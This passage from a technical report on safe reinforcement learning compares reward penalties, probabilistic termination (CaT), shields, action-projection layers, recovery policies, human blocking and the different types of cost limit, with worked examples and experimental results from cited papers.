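*Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* makes the penalty depend on the size of the violation. When the total cost first exceeds d, the agent receives a penalty of λ times all the cost so far in the episode. After that, it receives a penalty of λ times each new cost. The total penalty for an episode with total cost D is therefore λD if D is above d, and zero otherwise.

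The designer can choose λ to keep the probability of exceeding the limit below some number α. A sufficient value is

λ = (R_free − R_safe) / (αd)

where R_free is the best return with no limit and R_safe is the best return of any policy that never exceeds d. Suppose that these are 30 and 20, d is 25 and α is 5%. Then λ is 10 / 1.25 = 8. Each violating episode costs the agent at least 8 × 25 = 200 points. Violations can gain the agent at most 10 points on average, so the best policy exceeds the limit in at most 10/200 = 5% of episodes.

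The corresponding threshold for a limit on average cost is infinite if some policy's cost exactly equals the limit in every episode. For example, a robot with a limit of 25 hazard steps might take exactly 25 in every episode.

### Problems with penalties for an overspent budget

Moghimi and Ávila Pires criticise both kinds of penalty. In Sauté RL, the agent receives a reward of −n at every step over the budget, whether it is 1 unit over or 100. Once over the budget, it has no reason to stop incurring cost, and it learns little about which violations were nearly avoidable.

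Scaling the penalty by the cost fixes this but creates a jump at the limit. With d = 25 and λ = 2, the step that takes the total cost from 25 to 26 reduces the agent's reward by 52 points, while the next hazard step reduces it by only 2. The network that predicts future reward has to learn this jump from examples on both sides of the limit. Both methods also combine reward and penalty into one number, so the network's predictions become outdated if the designer changes the size of the penalty.

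Discounting the budget causes another problem. Dividing z by 0.99 at every step multiplies an unused budget by about 152 over 500 steps, so 25 becomes roughly 3,800. The agent has to learn how to behave across this range. Moghimi and Ávila Pires found that their method did substantially worse with a discounted budget than with simple subtraction.

The utility-constrained policies (UCP) method keeps the budget in the state but leaves the step-by-step rewards and costs unchanged. It predicts the whole distribution of future cost and uses a Lagrange multiplier to push the average excess over the budget towards zero. Low-cost episodes no longer offset high-cost ones, because an episode under budget counts as zero excess.

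On a task where a simulated car drives to goals past hazards, UCP exceeded the cost budget of 25 in 9.4% of episodes, compared with 36.4% for a version that limits average cost. Their returns were close, at 33.3 and 34.0 respectively.

This shows the value of penalising only the excess, but does not test the flat penalty or the jump at the limit. UCP also did much better than versions of Sauté RL and early termination on navigation tasks, although its more detailed cost predictions may account for part of the gap. According to Moghimi and Ávila Pires, an early-terminated version of TRPO had the highest return on the car task before UCP among model-free methods that met the limit.

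### Termination by degrees

A walking robot must respect many limits at once, such as the torque in each joint and the force on each foot. An untrained robot breaks at least one almost constantly, so ending every episode at the first violation would leave it nothing to learn from.

Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations", make termination a matter of probability. At each step, the probability is

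δ = max over i of pᵢ · min(1, vᵢ / mᵢ)

where vᵢ is the amount by which the robot exceeds limit i, or zero if it is within it. mᵢ is a running average of the largest recent excess, and pᵢ is the highest termination probability that the designer allows for that limit. The algorithm doesn't toss a coin or reset the robot. It multiplies the reward at that step, and every later reward in the episode, by 1 − δ.

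Suppose the torque limit is 3 newton-metres (Nm), the robot applies 3.6 Nm, the largest recent excess mᵢ is 1.2 Nm and pᵢ is 0.25. Then δ is 0.25 × 0.6/1.2 = 0.125, and the robot loses an eighth of its current and future reward. Ten such steps in a row would leave it with 26% of its later rewards. A smaller excess removes less reward, so the robot can learn to get back within the limit gradually. As it improves, mᵢ shrinks and the same excess removes more reward.

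Chane-Sane and colleagues set pᵢ to 1 for collisions and foot forces. For the other limits, they raised pᵢ from 0.05 to 0.25 during training so that the robot could explore early on. The method adds only a few lines of code to PPO.

In CaT, termination depends only on the violation at the current step. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) studies an observer, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, who becomes more likely to stop the agent as bad behaviour adds up. The agent doesn't know what bothers the observer and has to infer it from when they step in and when they don't. The method adds the observer's estimated total annoyance to the state, much as Sauté RL adds the remaining budget. Termination is part of the environment in this setting, whereas in CaT the designer adds it to train the robot.

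In simulation on flat ground, Chane-Sane and colleagues compared CaT with a version that ended all future reward at any violation. This all-or-nothing version earned no reward. CaT earned 682.9 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, while a constrained method called N-P3O earned 593.2 and exceeded it 8% of the time. The all-or-nothing version had to satisfy more than 60 constraints, some of which concerned only walking style, so simple termination can fail when there are many constraints. The comparison did not test the full method that Sun and colleagues proposed, because the all-or-nothing version resembled the early-terminated MDP but lacked the context network.

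The team then ran policies trained in simulation on a real four-legged robot, Solo-12. One version rewarded the robot for following speed commands, and a second made following them a constraint. Both applied the style constraints only on flat ground, while a third version applied them everywhere. The team tested each version 40 times on every obstacle.

| Version | Stairs, forwards | Stairs, sideways | Slope | Platform | Average success | Time over torque limit |
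|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed as reward | 100% | 42.5% | 97.5% | 77.5% | 79.4% | 0.5% |
| Speed as constraint | 97.5% | 85% | 95% | 85% | 90.6% | 1.7% |
| Style constraints everywhere | 50% | 40% | 30% | 17.5% | 34.4% | 3.7% |

When speed was a reward, the robot often would not climb the stairs sideways. Making speed a constraint fixed this but led to more torque violations, perhaps because the robot then had to trade one violation off against another. Requiring a level body everywhere made climbing very difficult and did not reduce the torque violations.

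Stępień, Kourdis and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Conditioned Loco-Manipulation Using Motion Priors*, used CaT to limit the force of a robot's feet on the ground as it learned to walk and reach by imitating recorded motions. In simulation, CaT cut the time the Solo-12 robot spent over the limit from 0.66% to 0.04% with one imitation method and from 0.87% to 0.09% with another. CaT also made the real robot move more gently. Without it, one policy made the robot jump when it reached the target, which could trigger a motor fault and shut it down.

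Satisfying this limit did not make the robots safer in every way. Under one imitation method, a simulated humanoid fell in 0.34% of episodes with CaT and 0.02% without it. Under the other, it never fell. Stępień and colleagues saw no clear trend in falls. They reported the best of five training runs for each method, so small differences may be due to chance.

### When negative rewards make violations pay

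Multiplying rewards by 1 − δ discourages violations only if the current and expected future rewards have a positive sum. Suppose a robot's reward at some step is −0.5 and a violation makes δ equal to 0.6. The algorithm multiplies the reward by 0.4, giving −0.2, so the violation raises the robot's reward by 0.3. If the robot also expects negative rewards later, the violation brings those closer to zero too.

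Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues (2026) identified this problem in *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm to work on the Moon. Designers often penalize a robot for using too much power or moving jerkily. Both tend to occur with high torque and speed, so the algorithm shrinks these penalties just when the robot is breaking its limits, and removes them entirely at δ = 1.

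A violation multiplies the sum of the current reward and the expected later rewards by 1 − δ, so it raises the score only if that sum is negative. If the sum is positive, a violation lowers the score, even when the sum includes some penalties. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues' conclusion that penalties push the robot towards violations is therefore too general. A clumsy robot early in training is most at risk, because it incurs penalties and gets little reward for the task.

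Their remedy is to make every reward term non-negative, so that ending the episode at a violation can only reduce the score. Instead of subtracting points for power use P, they add a reward proportional to exp(−P/μ), where μ is a constant. The exponential is 1 when the robot uses no power, 0.37 when P equals μ and close to 0 when P is much larger than μ.

They write that the original CaT paper did not address the issue. Chane-Sane and colleagues did assume non-negative rewards and noted that adding a large enough constant can ensure this, but they did not explain what goes wrong if a designer overlooks the assumption. In the example above, adding 1 to every reward turns −0.5 into 0.5, which a violation would reduce to 0.2.

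In 5,000 episodes of the lunar simulation, the robot never broke a limit whose maximum termination probability was 1. It exceeded the knee torque limit 0.006% of the time, compared with 13.92% for a robot trained without the less strict limits. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues did not train a robot with ordinary penalties for comparison, so the argument for non-negative rewards relies on the algebra.

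The robot still exceeded its speed limit 11.58% of the time. Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues point out that the farthest targets were 2.5 metres away, the distance it could cover in a 10-second episode at the limit of 0.25 metres per second. They describe such limits as strong preferences rather than guarantees, because a robot will accept a small loss of future reward if the task reward is large enough. Since δ depends only on the worst violation at each step, a robot that is badly over one limit also loses no additional reward by slightly exceeding another.

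According to the paper, a maximum termination probability of 1 rules out accepting violations in exchange for reward, because any violation would end all future reward. Under the paper's formula, this holds for yes-or-no events such as collisions, but a foot force slightly over its limit would still give a termination probability δ well below 1 if recent violations had been much larger.

### Constrained problems, unconstrained algorithms

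Chane-Sane and colleagues call CaT a constrained algorithm, and Sun and colleagues call the early-terminated MDP an unconstrained problem, but both methods change the reward and then run a standard algorithm on it. "Constrained" refers here to the designer's problem, and "unconstrained" to the problem the algorithm receives.

In an early-terminated MDP or Sauté RL, the designer still chooses a limit d. The environment compares each episode's cost with d, and the learning algorithm receives only states and rewards. Unlike a Lagrangian method, the algorithm never compares the policy's cost with the limit, so the penalty stays the same even if the trained policy exceeds d in a tenth of its episodes.

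CaT sets physical limits, such as 3 Nm of torque, but its algorithm does not limit how often the robot may exceed them. Chane-Sane and colleagues start from a problem that caps the probability of a violation, but the cap does not appear in the training procedure. The designer chooses the maximum termination probabilities and finds out afterwards how often the robot breaks its limits.

Safe DQN, an algorithm in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, is closer to a constrained method. It checks the recent episode with the highest cost. If that episode was within the limit, the algorithm cuts λ by 5%, down to a set minimum. Otherwise it leaves λ unchanged, so it can relax a penalty that is too strict but cannot strengthen one that is too weak.

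## Can an agent be made safe by changing its actions instead of its objective?

An agent can be made safe by changing its actions if something outside the learner can recognise dangerous actions and supply safe replacements. A safety filter checks each action before the agent carries it out, so it can prevent violations from the first step of training, before the agent has learned anything from a penalty or a cost limit. Designers have built filters from formal models, learned predictions, records of past accidents and the judgement of a person watching.

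### A shield built from a formal model

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) compute their filter, called a shield, before training starts. The designer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. The designer also supplies an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that can leave out probabilities and rewards but must include everything that can happen.

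An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which the environment always picks the worst outcome the abstraction allows, and the agent loses if it breaks a rule. Solving the game gives the set of states from which the agent can ensure it never loses, which excludes irrecoverable states. The shield permits only actions that are certain to keep the agent in this set.

One of their examples is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield does not let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres if nothing flows out. It also keeps the valve open until the level reaches 4 litres, because the tank could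 lose up to 3 litres before a closed valve can reopen. The game has 602 states, and building the shield took less than a second.

A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the agent choose and replace the choice if it is unsafe. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the rules hold during and after training, whatever learning algorithm the agent uses. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment consistent with the abstraction could then force a violation. Both results depend on the abstraction. If the real inflow reached 3 litres per second, the tank could overflow even with the shield working as designed.

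In tests by Alshiekh and colleagues, a shielded car learned to drive round a block faster than an unshielded one and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations and left the score unchanged. They acknowledge that the main drawback is needing a model, but argue that nobody can block unsafe actions without some idea of which ones are unsafe.

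### Projecting an action to the nearest safe one

A robot's motors accept any value in a range, so a filter cannot check every possible action in turn. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, add a safety layer that changes the proposed action as little as possible. It needs a physical quantity to keep below a limit C, such as a temperature or a position, and a prediction of how the action will change it:

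next value ≈ c + g·a

Here c is the current value, a is the action, and g is the sensitivity of the quantity to the action, which a small neural network estimates from the state. The nearest action predicted to respect the limit is

a* = a − λg, where λ = max(0, (g·a + c − C) / (g·g))

This λ is a Lagrange multiplier too, but it belongs to a single action and the layer computes it afresh at every step.

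Suppose a car is 12 metres from a wall and must stay at least 4 metres away. If position is measured from where the car is now, c is 0 and C is 8. The controller sets the car's speed for the next half second, so g is 0.5. If the policy proposes 20 metres per second, the car would travel 10 metres, 2 more than allowed. The layer computes λ = 2/0.25 = 8 and lowers the speed to 20 − 8 × 0.5 = 16, so the car travels exactly 8 metres. At the next step c is 8, and the same proposal of 20 gives λ = 40 and a speed of 0.

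A real car travelling at 16 metres per second and braking at 8 metres per second squared needs 16 metres to stop, but the wall is 4 metres away. The layer checked only one step ahead, so it let the car reach a state where a crash was unavoidable. Dalal and colleagues restrict their method to systems where a correction in one or a few steps is enough, and they allow for inertia by starting corrections early. In a task with a spaceship in a corridor, the layer began correcting when the ship came within 5% of the corridor's width from a wall.

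Their proof shows that a* is the nearest acceptable action if the linear prediction is right, some acceptable action exists and no more than one limit matters at a time. It does not prove that the robot will be safe. Over ten training runs on each of four simulated tasks, the agent with the layer had no violations in the test episodes that followed each training episode. Agents that instead received a penalty near the boundary had many violations at all six widths tested for the penalised zone. However, the researchers kept the size of the penalty fixed, so the result is weak evidence about penalties large enough to satisfy the formula for SMBPO.

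The safety layer also started with a predictor already trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task. Those episodes ended whenever the agent crossed a boundary. Dalal and colleagues compare this to industrial systems, where a cautious backup controller takes over at the limit. Without such a backup, collecting the data would be dangerous.

### A learned recovery policy

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, require neither a formal model nor a formula for the nearest safe action. They train two policies. The task policy maximises reward and ignores safety, and the recovery policy minimises the risk of a violation. A third network, the safety critic, estimates the risk of each proposed action as

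risk = E[γ_riskᵏ]

where k is the number of steps until a violation, and an episode with no violation counts as zero. If the risk exceeds a threshold ε, the recovery policy chooses the action instead. With γ_risk = 0.8 and ε = 0.3, a certain collision five steps away has a risk of 0.33 and triggers recovery, while one six steps away has a risk of 0.26 and does not.

Before training on the task begins, the critic and the recovery policy learn from recorded examples of violations. These might come from a person demonstrating collisions under controlled conditions, or from the robot's earlier accidents on other tasks. The examples need not show how to do the task.

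Training the task policy on the results of actions it did not choose could interfere with its learning. Thananjeyan and colleagues therefore record each step as if the robot had carried out the action the task policy proposed. If the task policy proposes driving into a wall and the recovery policy backs the robot away, the task policy learns that driving into the wall leads to moving backwards, which is true as long as the recovery policy is in place.

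The robot stays out of danger if the critic's estimates are correct and the recovery policy lowers the risk, but neither is guaranteed for learned networks. On six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's trade-off between successes and violations was 2 to 20 times better than the next best method's. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, the trade-off was three times better. These gains are large, but Recovery RL reduced violations without eliminating them, and SMBPO later did better on simulated running robots.

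### A person who overrides the agent

A person can recognise dangers that nobody has written down. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry and colleagues, 2017), a human watched an agent play three Atari games, which were slowed down for the purpose. Whenever the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the human substituted a safe action and the agent received a penalty. After four and a half hours, a neural network trained to imitate the human's decisions, called the Blocker, took over. The researchers set it to block too much rather than too little.

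The human doesn't need a model or any skill at the game, but must spot each catastrophe in time and know an action that prevents it. The researchers chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment, such as moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen in Pong. A mistake that inevitably leads to a catastrophe hundreds of frames later would be much harder to catch.

The agent had no catastrophes in Pong or Space Invaders, compared with more than 10,000 in each game without oversight. The Pong Blocker even stopped an agent that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, where the agent can die in more varied ways, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame. It did not reach zero because the agent found situations that the Blocker misjudged. The guarantee therefore depends on how attentive the human is and, later,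 on how well the Blocker imitates the human. Saunders and colleagues estimate that some other Atari games would take years of human time.

### Part of the environment or part of the policy?

Recovery RL's relabelling treats the filter as part of the environment, so the agent learns from the result of proposing an action, whether or not the filter changed it. A projection can instead form the last layer of the policy network, so that training accounts for how the filter changes each action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2026) compares the two arrangements. Unlike the filter in the car example, the filters in this paper accept only actions from which the agent can stay safe at all later times. This requires a model of the dynamics and a bound on disturbances.

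The best achievable return is provably the same under both arrangements. Given the same starting point and data, the learning updates are also identical for algorithms that sample actions from a distribution and learn only the value of each state, not of each action.

The arrangements differ for deterministic policies because the filter can turn different proposals into the same action, which Markgraf and colleagues call action aliasing. In the car example, proposals of 20 and 30 metres per second both become 16. Suppose the best speed is really 12. If the filter is part of the environment, a perfect critic gives every proposal above 16 the same value, so an agent proposing 20 gets no signal to slow down. If the filter is part of the policy, the critic evaluates only the executed speed and may correctly rate 12 above 16. But changing the proposal from 20 to 19 still gives 16, so the policy's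 gradient is zero and the agent cannot learn from that rating. With several motors, the agent loses only the part of the gradient at right angles to the boundary of the safe set.

Aliasing does less damage when the filter is part of the environment than when it is part of the policy. A critic's errors in practice can leave a slope where the true values are flat, which still gives the policy a gradient. When the gradient has to pass through the filter, the loss of gradient is exact and happens every time the filter corrects an action.

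The usual remedy is to subtract w times the squared size of the correction from the reward. With w = 0.1, the agent loses 1.6 points for proposing 20 and 19.6 for proposing 30, so it learns to propose lower speeds. Once the proposal is below 16, the ordinary reward can guide it to 12. When the filter is part of the policy, a reward penalty does not restore the missing gradient. Designers can instead penalise each correction directly in the policy's training objective, but this penalty covers only the current step and pushes proposals no further than the boundary. Markgraf and colleagues suggest adding a second critic that predicts all future corrections from the unfiltered proposal.

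They tested the deterministic algorithm TD3 on four simulated tasks. The table gives the mean return, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the best result among four values of w.

| Task | In environment, plain | In policy, plain | In environment, with penalty | In policy, best remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −10.5 | −13.2 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −66.3 | −42.8 | −44.3 |
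| Navigation | −34.2 | −51.3 | −32.7 | −26.1 |
| Energy management | −16.1 | −26.5 | −18.7 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, putting the filter in the policy was clearly worse than putting it in the environment on three tasks, as the theory suggests. With a remedy, it did at least as well by the researchers' statistical tests. The last column had an advantage, though, because it takes the best of eight attempts (two remedies at four weights each) against four. Training through the filter also took 3 to 12 times as long. For many designers, the plain filter in the environment will be the sensible place to start.

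### Is the policy safe, or only the policy with its filter?

All the systems in that table had a filter that kept them within their limits, but some of the underlying policies were far from safe on their own. On the quadrotor task, the plain policy with the filter in the environment needed 194 corrections per episode, and a strong penalty on corrections cut this to 46. On the energy task, penalties eliminated corrections but reduced the return somewhat. On the navigation task, the strongest penalty increased corrections from 84 to 97. Penalizing corrections is therefore not a dependable way to make the policy itself safe.

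An agent can learn to rely on a filter. If a shield replaces an unsafe action and the agent gets the reward for the replacement, the agent learns to rate the unsafe action as highly as the safe one. Alshiekh and colleagues accept this because the shield corrects the action anyway. They also consider punishing the agent for proposing the unsafe action, but this does not guarantee that the final policy avoids unsafe actions. They conclude that the shield has to stay on after training in both cases.

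In the Pong experiment, Saunders and colleagues trained an agent under human oversight, then stopped blocking its actions but penalized it for each catastrophe. The penalty exceeded the best possible return by 46 points, so a catastrophe was never worth it, yet the agent still caused them at a low rate. As it avoided the forbidden zone, its recent experience no longer included the penalty, and it gradually forgot how bad the zone was. It then had to enter the zone again to relearn this.

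Keeping the filter on is reasonable if it is cheap and reliable, and the same filter can then protect many different agents. But some filters need a detailed simulator that is available only during training. Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Learn With Imagination*, aim for a policy that stays safe after the filter is gone. Their method, S-3PO, uses a filter based on a danger score φ, which depends on such things as the robot's distance from an obstacle and how fast it is approaching. When the policy proposes action a and the filter substitutes a*, a simulator predicts both outcomes, and the policy incurs an "imaginary cost" of

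φ(after a) − φ(after a*)

This measures how much more dangerous the proposed action would have been than the corrected action the robot takes instead. If the score would have been 0.5 after the proposed action and is −0.1 after the corrected one, the imaginary cost is 0.6. A trust-region update like CPO's then tries to bring the expected value of each episode's highest imaginary cost down to a limit of zero.

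The researchers prove that if a policy starts in a safe state and never incurs an imaginary cost, it follows the same path without the filter and stays safe. The proof assumes deterministic dynamics and a perfect simulator. It doesn't cover a policy that still needs an occasional correction, because without the filter that policy's first mistake can take it into states it never saw in training.

The table compares S-3PO with an ordinary reward-maximising algorithm, TRPO, trained behind the same filter. It gives the average cost per episode at the end of training. For hazards the cost is the depth of intrusion, and for pillars it is 1 for each step in contact.

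| Task | TRPO, filter on | TRPO, filter off | S-3PO, filter on | S-3PO, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, 4 hazards | 0.014 | 0.071 | 0 | 0 |
| Point robot, 8 hazards | 0.015 | 0.087 | 0 | 0.171 |
| Point robot, 8 pillars | 0.071 | 0.691 | 0 | 0.015 |
| Four-legged ant, 1 hazard | 0.352 | 0.383 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-legged walker, 1 hazard | 0.206 | 0.354 | 0.267 | 0.344 |

With eight pillars, removing the filter raised TRPO's cost almost tenfold, while S-3PO's stayed near zero. S-3PO also learned to need fewer corrections, 0.02 per step compared with TRPO's 0.35. Its safer behaviour came with a 22% lower return without the filter, 2.03 compared with TRPO's 2.62.

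With eight hazards, S-3PO's policy had twice TRPO's cost once the filter was off. The walker incurred cost even with the filter on, which contradicts the claim of zero training violations. The filter's guarantee assumes a vehicle that can always produce the acceleration and turning it needs, and a walking robot may not be able to. Without the filter, the walker's final cost was higher than plain TRPO's 0.240, although TRPO had trained with no safety mechanism. The results average only two training runs, so small differences mean little, but they do not support treating an S-3PO policy as safe without testing it.

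### Is a filter a constrained method?

Many researchers count filtering actions as a constrained method, because a filter enforces a constraint at every state instead of on average. Dalal and colleagues describe the problem their safety layer addresses as a special case of a constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Thananjeyan and colleagues formulate the problem for Recovery RL as a CMDP with a limit on the probability of a violation. Wachi and colleagues list Recovery RL under constraints on states and present shielding as a way to enforce constraints written in logic. *SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a software package for comparing driving agents, gives the safety layer a "cost limit" of 0.02 and Recovery RL one of 0.1, but these are thresholds for judging a single action and don't cap the average cost of an episode.

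The argument against calling these methods constrained is that the learner has no cost limit to meet. Recovery RL's task policy maximises reward alone, which Thananjeyan and colleagues present as an advantage over methods that pursue reward and safety jointly. An agent behind a shield that replaces its actions needs no information about the shield. If the designer removes the recovery policy or the shield, an ordinary reward maximiser remains.

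The two sides describe different parts of the same system. The filtered agent obeys a constraint, but the algorithm that trains it is unconstrained as this report uses the term. In S-3PO, both the agent and the algorithm are constrained, because the method filters actions and also changes the policy to meet a limit of zero on imaginary cost.

A filter can also enforce a cumulative budget. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) assumes that the designer already has a cautious policy. Before each action, the method adds the cost so far in the episode to a pessimistic prediction of the future cost if the agent takes the action and the cautious policy then takes over. If the total reaches the limit d, the cautious policy takes control immediately. With d = 25, an agent that has used 18 units and faces a predicted 9 more would lose control at that step. Under assumptions that include a well-calibrated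 model, this keeps the discounted cost within the limit in every training episode with high probability. The limit is of the same kind as in a CMDP, but this method enforces it by switching policies, whereas a Lagrangian method adjusts the weight on cost.

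## Does meeting a cost limit show that an agent is safe?

Meeting a cost limit does not show that an agent is safe. The limit usually applies to average cost, so an agent can meet it despite a few disastrous episodes. The cost also covers only the dangers its designer thought of, so a constrained method can satisfy the limit and still produce an agent that is dangerous in other ways.

### An average that hides disasters

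Suppose two robots run episodes of 1,000 steps with a cost limit of 25. The steady robot spends 25 steps inside hazards in every episode. The erratic robot spends no steps inside hazards in 97.5% of its episodes, but all 1,000 in the other 2.5%. Its average cost is 0.025 × 1,000 = 25, so both robots meet the limit exactly.

A Lagrangian method does not favor either robot, since it is designed only to bring the average cost within the limit by the end of training. The erratic robot's average cost is also hard to measure. If each training batch contains 30 episodes, there is a 47% chance that a batch includes no bad episodes. The measured cost is then 0, and λ falls as it would for a perfectly safe robot.

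The limit of 25 does offer some protection, because the average cost would exceed it if more than 2.5% of episodes had 1,000 unsafe steps. But one such episode in 40 may be far too many if the hazard is a crowd of people.

### Stricter limits

Write C for the total cost of a single episode, so that J_c is the average of C. Ray and colleagues note that the CMDP framework extends to limits on other features of the cost. One is a chance constraint, which limits the probability of exceeding a budget b:

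P(C > b) ≤ α

With b = 25, the erratic robot exceeds the budget in 2.5% of episodes, so it passes if α is 5% and fails if α is 1%. The size of the excess makes no difference, so a robot with 26 unsafe steps in its bad episodes would get the same result as one with 1,000.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) does take the size into account. It is the mean cost of the worst fraction α of episodes, and a standard formula for it is

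CVaR_α(C) = min over η of [η + E[max(0, C − η)] / α]

For the erratic robot with α = 5%, the minimum is at η = 0 and equals 25/0.05 = 500. This is the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes, half of which cost 1,000 and half nothing. To lower it to 25, the robot would have to have a bad episode only once in 800.

Designers can also set a limit at every state:

E[c(s, a)] ≤ d for every state s that the agent can reach

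Here the average is only over the actions the policy might choose in state s. Being inside a hazard costs 1 whatever the robot does, so both robots exceed the limit if d is below 1. A limit on the average cost at each time step can be much weaker. The erratic robot's average cost at any given step is 0.025, because that average includes all the harmless episodes.

The strictest limits have to hold "almost surely", which means with probability one:

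P(C ≤ b) = 1

Setting b to 0 rules out violations altogether.

| Limit | Steady robot | Erratic robot |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost at most 25 | Meets it | Meets it |
| At most a 1% chance of exceeding 25 | Meets it | Fails (2.5%) |
| Mean of the worst 5% at most 25 | Meets it | Fails (500) |
| Average cost at most 0.1 in every state | Fails | Fails |
| At most 25 in every episode, almost surely | Meets it | Fails |
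| No violations, almost surely | Fails | Fails |

### Which limits imply which

If every episode has a cost of at most 25, the average cost of the worst 5% of episodes is also at most 25. If that average is at most 25, then so is the average over all episodes, and the chance that an episode's cost exceeds 25 is at most 5%. None of the reverse implications holds.

An agent can meet a limit on average cost and still violate a chance constraint with the same budget, or the reverse. Suppose the budget is 25 unsafe steps per episode. A robot with 27 unsafe steps in 90% of episodes and none in the rest meets the average limit, with an average of 24.3, but exceeds the budget in nine episodes out of ten. A robot with no unsafe steps in 95% of episodes and 1,000 in the others meets a chance constraint that lets 5% of episodes exceed the budget, but its average is 50, twice the limit.

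A much lower average limit can, however, guarantee a chance constraint. Wachi and colleagues compare seven common types of constraint by asking which policies each one allows. They call one constraint a conservative approximation of another if every policy that meets it also meets the other. Their main example uses the number of unsafe steps in an episode, N:

P(N ≥ 1) ≤ E[N]

An average of at most 0.01 unsafe steps therefore keeps the chance of ever entering an unsafe state at or below 1%. This bound can be very cautious. The erratic robot averages 25 unsafe steps, which is a thousand times its 0.025 probability of entering an unsafe state. At a limit of exactly 0, limiting the average is equivalent to limiting the probability, because a cost that is never negative can average 0 only if it is 0 with probability 1.

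Wachi and colleagues also show that a limit on an episode's total cost is equivalent to a limit on the cost of each step. An episode stays within its budget exactly when no step costs more than the remaining budget, which Sauté RL tracks. An almost-sure limit on each step, with a threshold that can change over time, can therefore express both an almost-sure budget and a fixed limit per step. They prove a similar result for average costs, but the threshold then depends on the policy's earlier costs, so a designer cannot set it in advance.

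Stricter limits usually reduce the return, and Wachi and colleagues let the choice depend on the application. Convenience also matters. Average costs add up step by step like rewards, so a Lagrangian method can combine the two using a single weight. Chance constraints over a whole episode do not add up this way, and most researchers who use them rely on approximations or strong assumptions about the dynamics. The widely used software packages in the survey mostly implement average limits and almost-sure budgets.

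### Limiting the risk from every reachable state

Zhou, Booher and colleagues (2024), in *Uniformly Safe RL with Objective Suppression for Multi-Constraint Safety-Critical Applications*, look for a limit that protects rare situations without forbidding every risky one. In their example, two vehicles meet at a narrow corridor. Entering is riskier than giving way, so a limit on individual states might forbid it altogether, even if the vehicles could pass safely.

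They propose a uniformly constrained MDP (UCMDP), which limits the expected future cost from every situation that the policy can reach:

Q_c(s, a) ≤ ε for every reachable state s and action a

Q_c is the average discounted cost from that point on. Suppose the erratic robot's bad episodes are the ones that start on a wet floor. An ordinary limit applies to the average cost over wet and dry starts together, whereas a UCMDP also applies the limit to wet starts separately, and there the robot clearly exceeds it.

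Taken literally, the condition is stricter than the corridor example suggests. Q_c includes the cost of the current state, so it is at least 1 in any unsafe state where the agent still has to act. An ε below 1 therefore rules out every policy that could enter such a state, however rarely. It allows a small risk of violation only if the violation ends the episode.

Solving a UCMDP with Lagrange multipliers would take a separate multiplier for every state and action. Zhou and colleagues replace these with a formula, in a method they call Objective Suppression. When the policy is updated, the value of the task has a weight of

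exp(−κ × total predicted risk)

where κ is a setting that the designer chooses. With κ = 3, a predicted risk of 0.05 leaves 86% of the task's weight, while a risk of 1 leaves only 5%. The weight on avoiding each danger rises with its predicted risk.

The derivation assumes that ε is small, and ε does not appear in the final formula. Objective Suppression on its own therefore never compares cost with a limit, which makes it closer to a penalty that grows with danger than to a constrained method. The update also weights states by how often the agent visits them, so a rare state can have little influence unless its predicted risk is high enough to make up for its rarity.

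Zhou and colleagues tested Objective Suppression by adding it to Recovery RL, which switches to a recovery policy when predicted risk is high. They compared the combination with Recovery RL alone and with a tuned fixed penalty. In one task, a simulated four-legged "ant" had to avoid moving obstacles without collapsing. The other task used a simulated car.

| Task and method | Task reward | Collisions | Collapses (ant) or lane violations (car) |
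|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, fixed penalty | 1,134 | 69.7 | 0.39 |
| Ant, Recovery RL | 1,280 | 6.47 | 0.42 |
| Ant, Objective Suppression, κ = 3 | 1,215 | 4.36 | 0.43 |
| Ant, Objective Suppression, κ = 1 | 1,176 | 2.93 | 0.54 |
| Car, fixed penalty | 159 | 0.55 | 63.0 |
| Car, Recovery RL | 125 | 0.24 | 33.4 |
| Car, Objective Suppression | 83 | 0.078 | 13.0 |

With κ = 3, the ant had a third fewer collisions than under Recovery RL and lost only 5% of its reward. Setting κ = 1 led to even fewer collisions, which is odd because it suppresses the task less. The car's collisions fell by two-thirds, but it also lost a third of the reward it earned under Recovery RL, a loss Zhou and colleagues describe as small. Since the car earns reward by making progress along its route, some of the drop in collisions may come from driving less.

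A variant of the method improved the collision rate by 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL on recorded driving data from Nuro, the company where most of the authors work. Nuro then used the variant on real vehicles. Zhou and colleagues say the results mirrored the simulation, but they give no figures.

The method had fewer violations on average in these experiments, but the paper reports no tail measure such as CVaR, so it is unclear whether the method prevents the rare disasters that motivated it. The experiments also do not include a Lagrangian method with an ordinary average limit, so they cannot show what the uniform limit adds.

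### When the cost leaves something out

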